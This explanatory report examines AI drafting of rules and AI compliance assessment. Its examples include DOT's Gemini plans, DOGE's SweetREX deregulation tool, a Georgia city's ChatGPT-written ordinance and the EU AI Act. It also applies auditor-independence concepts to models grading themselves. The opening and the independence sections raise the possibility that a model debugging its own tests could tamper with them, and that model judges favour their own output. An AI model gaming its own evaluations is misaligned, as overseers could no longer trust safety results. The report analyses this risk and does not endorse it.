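# Using AI models to draft regulation and assess compliance, and the independence problem when a model assesses itself

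## What is handed to the model, and what independence means

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic used the model to debug the software that was testing it (*System Card*, 2026). The company acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could tamper with its own tests in this way, but it saw no significant risk in this case.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can write, summarise and answer questions. Much of the work of regulation is reading and writing documents, which suits such models. A government agency can have a model draft a rule and the analysis that justifies it. A regulator or a company can have one assess compliance, which means judging whether a system or a company meets a rule's requirements. A developer, the company that trains a model, can have one assess how safe a model is. This report calls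 the model that drafts, searches, grades or judges the assessing model, and the model under review, if there is one, the assessed model. People who had no part in the work rely on the result and can seldom redo it, so they have reason to ask who made the assessing model.

### Drafting a rule

The US Congress writes many statutes in general terms, and federal agencies supply the details in rules that have the force of law. Agency lawyers, economists and technical specialists normally write these rules, and much of what they write is argument. The agency explains the problem, its legal authority, its evidence and its choices in a preamble that comes before the regulatory text. For major rules, it also estimates costs and benefits. "Regulatory analysis" here means all of this justification, including the agency's later replies to public comments.

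Under a 1993 executive order, agencies must submit significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review before the rules become final, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its overview of the process. OIRA usually finishes within 90 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), a guide from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). It may need only 45 days for a rule it has seen before, and it can extend a review once, by 30 days.

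The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites written comments from anyone. The law requires this invitation but doesn't set a comment period; the executive order recommends at least 60 days. The agency reads the comments, revises the text where it finds them persuasive, and answers the important ones in a new preamble. If the rule is significant, the agency sends it back to OIRA before publishing the final version.

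A language model could help at any of these points, by writing the text and preamble, sorting thousands of comments, or drafting the replies. The US Department of Transportation has planned to draft rules with AI. OIRA's reviewers and the judges who hear challenges to a rule treat the preamble as the agency's own reasoning. Companies that must obey the rule use the preamble to work out what the agency meant.

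### Assessing compliance

Once a rule exists, somebody has to judge who meets it. The most developed example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets demanding requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III; the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Others, covered by Annex I, are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act calls this a conformity assessment.

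Under the EU AI Act, providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves. Under *Article 43* (European Commission), every Annex III category except biometrics follows a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. Under *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

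Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, face stricter rules. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. AI in Annex I products follows the procedure in the safety law for that product. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III categories, but for now self-assessment is the European default for stand-alone systems, even when no language model is used in the assessment.

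The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Lawmakers chose the later dates because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were both behind schedule. With some exceptions for public authorities, a system on the market before its starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly.

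*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models assess compliance with the Act, lists regulators, consultants and internal audit teams as the people who do this work. They may draw on technical documentation, source code and interviews with staff. The estimates collected in the study reach two and a half days and €7,500 per system, and as much as 17% of the cost of an AI project. That sum would matter little to a large company but might matter to a small one with several products, which helps to explain the interest in automating the work. Customers and supervisory authorities rely on the outcome. So do the job applicants or borrowers whom the system will rank, though they are unlikely ever to see the file.

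### Assessing a model's safety

Developers test their own models before release to learn, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives its users or sabotages their work. Developers describe the tests and results in a system card. They may also write a risk report, which uses the evidence to argue how much risk their models pose.

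When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, for example, specialist teams evaluated the model's dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safety standard the model needed. External testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran some of the evaluations, and Anthropic ran the rest.

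One question in the assessment was whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had roughly reached the thresholds the company had set for ruling this out with automated tests, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job. They may well have been right, but they were assessing their own employer's product.

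Model judges, models that score or label another model's output or their own, now do part of the reading. Business customers and governments use the conclusions to decide what to do with a model, and those decisions affect the public. A third-party audit, a review by a body that neither built the assessed model nor belongs to its developer, would give all of them a second opinion.

### What auditors mean by independence

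Auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have, and their terms for it are useful here. The international code of ethics for accountants, published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024), divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means that reviewers reach their conclusions free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the reviewer's integrity or objectivity. An auditor who owns shares in a client may be honest and still lack independence in appearance. The code requires both kinds, which is sensible because readers of an audit opinion cannot inspect the auditor's mind.

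The code lists five kinds of threat to a reviewer's judgement, and two of them fit AI assessment especially well. A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will improperly sway the reviewer. A self-review threat is the risk that reviewers will not properly evaluate their own or a colleague's earlier work when their new judgement relies on it. IESBA's example is an accountant who prepares the feasibility study for a company's purchase of another business and then decides how to account for the purchase.

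A threat does not prove bias. The accountant has to ask whether an informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the cause, apply safeguards that reduce the threat, or give up the work.

### When the reviewer is a tool

The code binds accountants and has no authority over AI developers or regulators, so it applies to them only by analogy. A language model may not be neutral, even though it owns no shares and has no career to protect. Under IESBA's 2023 revisions, which cover technology in general, a self-review threat may arise when a tool embodies the knowledge, expertise or judgement of the accountant or the accountant's employer. If a firm builds its own view of how fast machinery loses value into a program, and then checks its accounts with that program, the check will confirm the firm's view. A developer runs a similar risk if the same ideas about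 harmful behaviour shape both the assessed model's training and the instructions for the model judge.

Self-interest is harder to apply to a language model. The code's technology examples of self-interest mostly concern competence, such as a tool unsuited to its purpose or an accountant who cannot explain how it works. With a language model, the more obvious interest is the maker's. It could influence the model through the choice of training examples, standing instructions that the maker adds, or an update halfway through a review. This may happen unintentionally, for example if a company trains its model to be tactful about the company's products and the model also plays down their faults. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens often enough to matter. The people operating the tool have interests too. A team with a release date wants the tests to pass, regardless of which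 software reads the results.

Independence of mind is hard to apply to a program in a way that an auditor could use. A workable substitute is to check whether the tool errs more often in favour of the party with a stake. This is easier to check in a tool than in a person, because a tester can submit the same file a hundred times with only the company's name changed, or submit cases that experts have already decided, and count the mistakes. Independence in appearance applies almost unchanged, because an outsider can still ask who trained the tool, who can alter it and who gains from a lenient result.

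Self-review also works differently in a model. People may go easy on their own work out of pride, or because the reasoning that misled them the first time still looks sound, and only the second reason has an obvious counterpart in a model. A model that missed a flaw while writing a document may miss it again while checking, and so may another model with similar training. Mistakes that two models make on the same cases are called correlated errors. A model judge may also show self-preference, scoring its own output higher than the quality warrants. Neither problem requires a motive, so the usual remedies for conflicts of interest, which work on motives, may fix neither.

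The person who receives the tool's output can also be biased. IESBA warns accountants about automation bias, the tendency to favour what an automated system produces even when human reasoning or contrary information casts doubt on it. This bias can lead an official with no conflict of interest to sign a bad draft.

IESBA's staff published *Emerging Technologies* (2026), guidance for accountants, in July, and IESBA (2026) announced that the next publication would address AI. The board plans no further changes to the code for now, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*.

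European law regulates the organisations that assess AI more strictly than the tools they use. Under the European Commission's *Article 31*, which gives the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies, such a body must be independent of the provider, any other operator with an economic interest in the assessed system, and the provider's competitors. The body may still use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. The article sets no specific condition on who made the software the body uses to read a provider's documents.

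### Four steps of closeness

The tool can stand nearer to or further from whatever is under review. Four steps cover the cases that matter here.

| Step | Relation of the tool to the review | Example | Main new concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No stake | The maker neither gains nor loses by the result | An agency drafts a rule on lorry brakes with a general-purpose model | Ordinary error and automation bias |
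| 2. Regulated maker | The rule binds the maker | An agency drafts a rule for AI developers with a model from one of them | The maker's self-interest |
| 3. Sibling | The tool and the assessed model come from the same developer and share data or training methods | A developer's older model grades its new one | Correlated errors, on top of the developer's interest in a good result |
| 4. Same model | The tool is the assessed model | Claude Opus 4.6 debugs its own tests | Self-review in the strict sense |

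A model's place on this scale depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 would be at step 1 for the rule on lorry brakes, step 2 for a rule that binds Anthropic, and step 3 when grading a later Claude model.

A competitor's model does not belong at step 1, because it comes from a company that might gain from a harsh verdict. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of competitors, which fits this concern. If the same rule binds both companies, the competitor's model belongs at step 2.

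Some compliance assessments are closer to step 4 than they appear. A company might build a system for ranking job applicants on top of a licensed language model, then use the same model to check the system's technical documentation under internal control. The model doing the checking is then also the main component of the system under assessment, though the company may think of it as office software.

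The steps measure closeness, not accuracy. A weak model with no stake may miss faults that a strong sibling would catch, and the developer's newest model may be the most capable one available. Whoever picks the tool may therefore have to give up some competence for independence, or the reverse.

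## Drafting rules and their supporting analysis with AI

When a US Transportation Department lawyer drafts a brake standard with Google's Gemini, Google has little stake in the result, and the main worry is ordinary error. An invented citation is much easier to find than an omitted public comment, because the lawyer can look up the citation and discover that it doesn't exist, while nothing in the draft shows that the software left a comment out.

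Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests that agencies treat a model like a junior employee whose work a manager must review, and avoid using it where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision by reading that decision, but checking that the rule fits every relevant decision would require repeating the research. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, also warns that models tend to agree with the person asking and may answer the same question differently at different times.

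### Finding rules to change

The federal rulebook runs to thousands of pages, and officials have traditionally reviewed it by hand. Scholars were discussing AI for this job before ChatGPT existed. The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021) describes an article by Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, who warned that using AI this way might leave the public with less transparency and accountability. A model can read the whole rulebook and list the sections that repeat one another or refer to programmes that have closed, but someone still has to find out whether anyone relies on a rule that seems obsolete.

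The Trump administration has tried this on a large scale. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, planned to run about 200,000 federal rules through an AI tool and delete about half of them, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarises documents and interviews obtained by the Washington Post. The tool had already produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. One HUD employee said it had made several errors.

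The instructions for HUD's SweetREX tool became public through a records request and appear in the agency's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). Each row of a spreadsheet holds one section of regulation. The model enters YES or NO to indicate whether a statute requires the section, and it highlights clauses to delete even in sections that should stay. HUD staff mark each answer AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE and explain their changes. Lawyers then upload the spreadsheet and get back a marked-up regulation and drafts of the documents needed to repeal it.

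Staff had the final word, but the form favored deletion. DOGE told them to treat elimination as "the default case". An employee who overrode the model to keep a section was supposed to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, while overriding it to delete a section took one sentence. Over hundreds of rows, that difference could affect the outcome more than any single misreading of the law.

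The YES or NO answer can also mislead, because a section may be lawful and useful even though no statute requires it. DOGE's instructions to the model were more than 8,000 words long and included nine criteria for flagging a rule. Some criteria are legal, such as whether a rule goes beyond its statute, and others concern policy, such as whether a rule places undue burdens on small businesses or impedes innovation. A model can find the statute and collect evidence about the burdens, but an accountable official should decide how much burden is too much.

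It is unclear whether HUD has changed any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register would show whether it has (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*). HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

The Treasury has been more open. According to Ascher, it has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the regulatory documents. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the National Taxpayers Union welcomed the Treasury's inventory of AI uses, which covers sixty at the Internal Revenue Service alone, as a step towards transparency. But readers of a new tax rule would also need to know whether staff had used the tool on it.

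Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, doubts that agencies need this help. She argues that they already know which rules to write and that corporate and political opposition delays those rules. Her argument is stronger for new rules than for obsolete ones, which may survive only because nobody has time to remove them. But people can often identify obsolete rules without software. The Transportation Department's road-safety agency received nearly forty comments identifying vehicle standards that may be out of date, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington.

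### Drafting the text

In December 2025 the Transportation Department showed more than 100 staff how to draft a rule with its version of Gemini. ProPublica revealed the department's plan to draft rules this way in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience, entered some keywords and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a rule to public comment.

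One employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Three people in the room said the presenter showed little concern about invented material, because staff would be there to catch it.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He told a meeting in January that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he also said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need even "a very good rule". That standard may suit the correction of an out-of-date address better than it suits the department's rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

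Staff objected that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries and deaths. One employee thought the presenter wanted to turn their jobs into proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department also had fewer people to proofread, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

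The 80 to 90% figure is one person's memory of a presentation, and ProPublica reports no measurement behind it. Even if a model could write that share of the words, the figure could overstate how much of the work it can do. The explanation in a notice is often far longer than the rule, so a model could write nine-tenths of the document and leave the hardest part undone.

The missing text may be a temporary problem, since the demonstration took place a year ago and a newer model or a better prompt might well produce it. Better models would not resolve Ascher's complaint, however. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher objects that the department seems to want models to make the decisions as well as support them.

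Outsiders can see little of what has happened since. ProPublica reported in January that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Nobody has publicly identified a published rule as the product of the plan, though one may exist. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected.

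On 3 June 2026 the department's road-safety agency published 14 final rules removing obsolete text from vehicle standards, according to Covington. A model would suit such routine work, but an agency can also do it without AI, so the number of rules is not evidence that Gemini wrote them.

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, offers a much better view of AI drafting because its city manager, Lee Spell, released the entire ChatGPT history from his free account. It contains 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. Spell was responding to a records request from the reporter Steven Hsieh, who sent more than 150 of them to over 120 local governments for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Some governments refused, many are still searching, and a handful sent screenshots.

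Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and on 23 December 2025 he asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including the preamble, the water and noise standards and the rules for testing generators. Less than three months later, the city council passed the ordinance 3–0, with one member absent. Before the vote, one council member praised the work without knowing who had done it.

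DeKalb's drafters had already decided much of what such an ordinance should cover, which made ChatGPT's task easier. Lawyers also borrow from one another's texts, but a noise limit written for the edge of Atlanta may be wrong for a small coastal city, and the draft will read just as smoothly either way. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. Kingsland's council also lacked a reason to examine the numbers more closely, because nobody had told the members where the numbers came from.

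Still, Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. He told Transformer that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and get out into the field. Without an AI draft, a town like his may hastily copy another county's ordinance or have no ordinance.

Porto Alegre in Brazil did this before Kingsland. In 2023 it enacted one of the first known AI-generated ordinances, Transformer notes, and few officials anywhere have volunteered that AI helped to write a law.

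### Writing the preamble

The presenter at the Transportation Department reportedly called most of what goes into a preamble "word salad". Preambles are long, and a model can write in their style. It can summarise a statute's history, explain technical reasons in plain English and set out the alternatives the agency considered. Ascher also suggests using a model to argue against a proposal, which a team that has already made up its mind may not do well.

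An official has to supply the reasons for a rule. If the agency picks a rule and then asks a model to justify it, the preamble will read as though the reasons came first. Courts expect a rule to rest on reasoned decisions, but they and the companies that have to obey the rule may then rely on reasons that no official weighed. The agency may also miss flaws in its own reasoning. Ascher quotes Dooling as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," and people often discover that an argument doesn't work while trying to write it down.

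Invented references are the most familiar failure, and staff can catch them by looking up every source. Staff need longer to notice when a real study does not support the sentence that cites it. Important studies that the model left out are even harder to notice, because the reviewer has to know they exist.

An agency is supposed to rely on the rulemaking record, the file of evidence and comments it has assembled for the rule. Skerry worries that a general-purpose model may draw on junk science, or on material that somebody published to influence the rule. She argues that checking all the model's material, and finding what was missing, would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves.

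That seems plausible for a disputed chemical standard that a model drafts from scratch. It is less convincing if staff have already chosen fifty studies and ask the model to explain and cite only those. The reviewer can then check each passage against those studies, although the model could still misread a study or give too much weight to a weak one.

There is little public evidence of such errors in US rules. Skerry quotes a court complaint in which Student Defense, a legal group for students, refers to news reports that the Department of Health and Human Services and the Food and Drug Administration relied on false AI-generated information. The quoted passage does not identify a rule that used the false material. Agencies rarely disclose where they used AI, so a short list of known errors is weak evidence that there are few.

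### Estimating costs and benefits

In a cost-benefit analysis, one unsupported number can decide the outcome. Suppose 100 people a year die in crashes that better lorry brakes might prevent, the brakes would cost $150 million a year, and the agency values each prevented death at $13 million. If the brakes would prevent 20% of the deaths, the annual benefits are $260 million and the rule looks worthwhile. If they would prevent only 10%, the benefits are $130 million, which is less than the cost. If an AI model supplies the 20% figure because it sounds reasonable, a guess has decided the outcome, even if the arithmetic is correct.

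A model can still help by building the spreadsheet, checking the arithmetic and recalculating the result under dozens of assumptions. Skerry cites supporters who say AI could compare more variables, and more of the links between them, than people can. She doubts the results would be accurate enough to stand up in court.

People also have to decide questions that data alone can't settle: which harms count, what would happen without the rule, and how to treat benefits that have no market price, such as cleaner air. In the brake example, the $13 million is partly a value judgement, but the 20% is a factual claim and needs a study that readers can look up. A reviewer with time for only one check should choose the number that would reverse the conclusion if it were wrong.

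DOGE promised in its slides that SweetREX would include a "basic economic impact" in its drafts, with a complex version to follow "in a month or so". One of the tool's nine criteria was already whether a rule's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits, "based on a high-level policy consideration". A model could therefore mark a rule for deletion on cost grounds before anyone had calculated those costs and benefits.

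### Sorting and answering comments

Sorting comments is probably the most common use of AI in American rulemaking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Transportation Department uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

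Those labels help staff sort a large number of comments, but a rulemaking isn't a vote. One engineer's comment showing that a proposed test cannot work may matter more than 10,000 form letters. If the label records her only as an opponent, it omits her explanation of why the test fails, which the agency needs.

SweetREX goes further. According to DOGE's slides in HUD's documents, it can analyse hundreds of thousands of comments in a few minutes and group them by argument. Agency lawyers merge similar groups and select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software emails them a draft a few minutes later. Because the lawyers choose from a list the model has written, they may never learn of the engineer's argument if the model misses it or merges it with general complaints about cost.

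*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a similar warning that AI could filter out comments officials ought to see. Junior staff can also skip or misread comments, but a tool can repeat the same mistake across every docket where an agency uses it.

Ascher proposes two ways to test such a tool. An agency could run it on comments from an old rulemaking and compare the summary with the one staff wrote at the time. On a new rule, staff could independently pick out comments they consider important and check whether the tool's summary covers them.

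Checking a random sample of comments would be much less useful. Suppose 20,000 comments arrive, 40 of them raise points that the agency must answer, and the tool misses two of the 40. A random sample of 200 comments has only about a 2% chance of including either missed comment, so staff would almost certainly find no errors and might report accuracy of 99% or better. Staff need to measure how many of the important comments the tool found.

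A model can help answer the comments by gathering the relevant passages from the record, drafting replies and keeping them consistent, but an official must decide whether a comment should change the rule. A poor reply may politely restate the objection and reject it without addressing the commenter's evidence, and good prose makes this easy to miss. Skerry cites critics who fear that agencies would engage less with the public if AI both read the comments and drafted the replies.

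The Education Department may already be doing some of this. Student Defense believes the department has used AI to review and answer comments, and has sued for the records. The group says the department failed to respond to its records request for about three months.

Commenters can use AI too. Southern California's air-pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to Skerry. Agencies that receive that many comments will struggle to process them without some automation, which strengthens the case for sorting tools. But using these tools also gives campaigners a reason to learn which kinds of comments they pick out.

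### How much time it saves

In slides included in HUD's documents, DOGE estimated that lawyers would spend 30 hours on each section of regulation without AI and 1.2 hours with it. Drafting the proposal and drafting the final rule would each drop from ten hours to half an hour, and handling comments would drop from ten hours to 12 minutes. The slides were a sales pitch, and they cite no timed trial to support these estimates.

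In its estimate for comments, DOGE assumed that more than 100,000 would arrive. For a rule with a single section, 12 minutes would give a lawyer about seven thousandths of a second per comment. Even the ten hours DOGE assumed for the old method would allow about a third of a second. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", and that the work often took weeks even on rules the department wanted out quickly.

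This error may understate the time the tool could save. If people need weeks, software that did the same job in minutes would save more time than DOGE claimed, but it is unclear whether the tool does the same job.

Even if Gemini writes the first draft of a significant rule in 20 minutes, the two White House reviews and the comment period can take more than six months in total. For minor changes, agencies can shorten the process with a direct final rule, which skips the proposal stage. SweetREX drafts both a proposal and a direct final rule, because doing both takes little extra effort, and staff recommend which to use. Their recommendation depends on whether anyone is likely to object, and if they are wrong, the public could lose its chance to comment before the agency acts.

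Checking also takes time. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, objects to DOGE's plan to allow a human just 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal, and argues that an agency working this way has abandoned its duty to deliberate. Ascher would have agencies generate only as much text as their human reviewers can check. By that standard, a department that is losing lawyers should produce fewer AI drafts, even though the shortage is what makes them attractive.

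At an event covered by Newhouse (2025), experts worried about officials relying on an AI answer because it seems confident. They also said agencies need staff who understand AI, at a time when many such people had left the government.

### Better decisions or better paperwork

The case for drafting with AI does not depend on DOGE's numbers. Federal rules can take months or years to write, and a delayed safety rule may cost lives. Small agencies and towns lack specialists. Ascher points out that a future administration may inherit more work and fewer people. It would then need help, whatever it thought of the current administration's methods. A model can compare a new definition with every earlier use of the term, which few people have the patience to do. The National Academy of Public Administration argues that putting rules into a form that software can read would help agencies coordinate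 them, review old ones and find duplication. It would also help the public find the parts that concern them.

Caputo (2026) makes a more ambitious argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, that AI could help make the state "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could follow how it reaches its decisions. Governments need expert agencies to deal with complex technology, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. In response, the law has come to require records, explanations and more procedure. Caputo argues that as these requirements accumulated, they made government slower and harder to understand.

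In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) accepts that AI could make agencies more capable but doubts that they would use the capability well. He argues that Caputo describes what agencies could produce but leaves out what their officials want. An agency that has settled on a policy for political reasons could use a model to produce a longer and more polished justification for it. Outsiders would have more to read but still would not know why the agency had acted.

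Broughel thinks AI could also make the public comments that agencies receive less informative. In a survey of 52 federal programme offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so it was a sign that the sender had something at stake and something to say. If anyone can generate an expert-sounding comment with almost no effort, officials may start to discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write.

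The comment process had serious faults before generative AI. Large companies dominated it, and some sent agencies volumes of technical material that others could not afford to answer. Broughel also cites an official finding that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. AI drafting could let a tenants' group write the kind of comment that only a trade association could once afford. Whether this benefit outweighs the extra noise depends partly on whether agencies can still recognise first-hand knowledge.

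In a reply published with the essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI well and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks powerful AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. If an agency can generate a 300-page justification overnight, its critics can use a model to search it for contradictions and unsupported numbers the next morning.

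The early American examples fit Broughel's account better. DOGE made elimination the default and collected the explanations afterwards, and the Transportation Department's general counsel talked about "flooding the zone". Neither office seems to have adopted AI to explain itself more clearly. But both belong to one administration that is unusually eager to move fast, and another government might use the same tools with more care.

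Caputo's reply depends on what the overseers can obtain. A critic who has only the finished preamble can use a model to test whether the stated reasons are sound. To find out whether officials acted on those reasons, the critic would also need the prompts, earlier drafts and the options the agency rejected.

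## Court review and disclosure of rules drafted with AI

A company or campaign group that objects to a federal rule can ask a court to strike it down, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act requires judges to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges look for what lawyers call reasoned decision-making, which means that the agency examined the evidence, considered the factors Congress wanted it to consider, explained its choice and answered the significant public comments. They don't ask whether they would have chosen the same rule.

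The usual list of failures comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. An agency can lose if it relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, note that language models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. A model may, for instance, invent a fact or miss part of a record that is too long for it to process.

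Ascher and Lewis also draw on older cases about mathematical models. An agency that sets a pollution limit with a computer simulation must explain the simulation's assumptions and defend them against challenge. They conclude that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose the model, what it asked and how it checked the answers. The analogy works best where the model supplies a number or picks an option. It is weaker where the model only edits the prose of an official who has already worked out the reasons, because the agency then has little method to defend.

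### A brake rule in court

Suppose the Transportation Department requires better brakes on lorries, a model writes the preamble, and a hauliers' association sues. The preamble cites a study for the claim that the brakes will prevent 20% of deaths in lorry crashes, but no such study exists. If the benefits exceed the costs only at that figure, the rule has lost its support and a judge would probably send it back to the department. If five real studies support the figure, the rule may survive, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to consider whether an error did any harm.

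The department also had a model summarise the comments, and the summary left out an engineer's comment showing that the required braking test cannot work on a wet track. The final preamble doesn't answer her. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning that depending on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments, though the limits of that rule are unclear. More simply, the hauliers can compare her comment with the preamble to show that the department never replied, and they don't need to know why it didn't.

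Suppose that every study is real and the engineer gets her answer, but an official picked the standard as a favour to a brake manufacturer and then had the model write a safety case for it. Courts reject reasons that government lawyers think up after a lawsuit begins, but the agency published these reasons with the rule. The Supreme Court also rejected a "contrived" reason in a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census, but the challengers in that case had internal emails and testimony. The hauliers would probably lose because they have only a well-argued preamble to point to.

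An AI-written preamble can also be lawful. If officials compared three braking standards, chose one for reasons they could state, and checked the draft against the studies and comments, a judge would have little to object to. Jones and Ünel say in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that an agency may have a stronger legal position if the model sets out several standards and officials choose among them than if the model proposes one and the agency adopts it without further explanation.

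### What a challenger would have to know

Anyone can find the invented study and the unanswered comment in the public file, but the file doesn't show the favour to the manufacturer. Dooling's argument matters most in cases like the favour. In her September 2026 abstract on Legal Theory Blog, she first points out that to argue in court that an agency misused AI, a challenger must know which rules the agency drafted with it. Agencies do not announce this rule by rule, and readers cannot tell from the text, so people who might have a case don't know that they have one.

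The presumption of regularity makes this harder to fix. As Kranz (2025) describes it in *When Government Gets It Right*, judges ordinarily believe what an agency tells them about how it reached a decision, what material it relied on and why it acted. Some courts have recently become more sceptical. A challenger can overcome the presumption with clear evidence of improper conduct, but that evidence is usually in the agency's internal files, and judges seldom open those files without first seeing some evidence.

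Dooling accepts that the public has never really known who writes rules. Agencies don't usually name the staff who worked on a rule or disclose whether an outside group supplied the wording. She argues that this may have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI destroys it. That goes a little far, since an agency can use a model and still control every sentence, but outsiders can't tell which agencies do.

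The Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to disclose how, according to Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*. Someone challenging the rule could ask about that use, but would hardly have a case on that basis alone.

Dooling would object to some AI drafting even if agencies disclosed it. In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that officials who have a duty to reason can breach it by letting others write for them, because people do much of their thinking as they write. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she extends the duty to editing, since a busy editor easily accepts the draft's framing. She would still let an agency's own staff write rules for a cabinet secretary, because a rule is the work of the whole agency.

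Her test therefore depends heavily on who counts as an insider. An employee who spends a week questioning a model's draft may think harder than one who copies most of an old preamble, yet only the first seems to fail her test.

### Whether it matters who wrote the reasons

Jones and Ünel, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, doubt that the Act will do much to restrict agencies' use of AI. If an agency bases the published rule on evidence, responds to the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, they think a court is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI unless something else makes the judge suspicious. If the agency ignores key evidence, the rule will fail in court whether or not AI drafted it.

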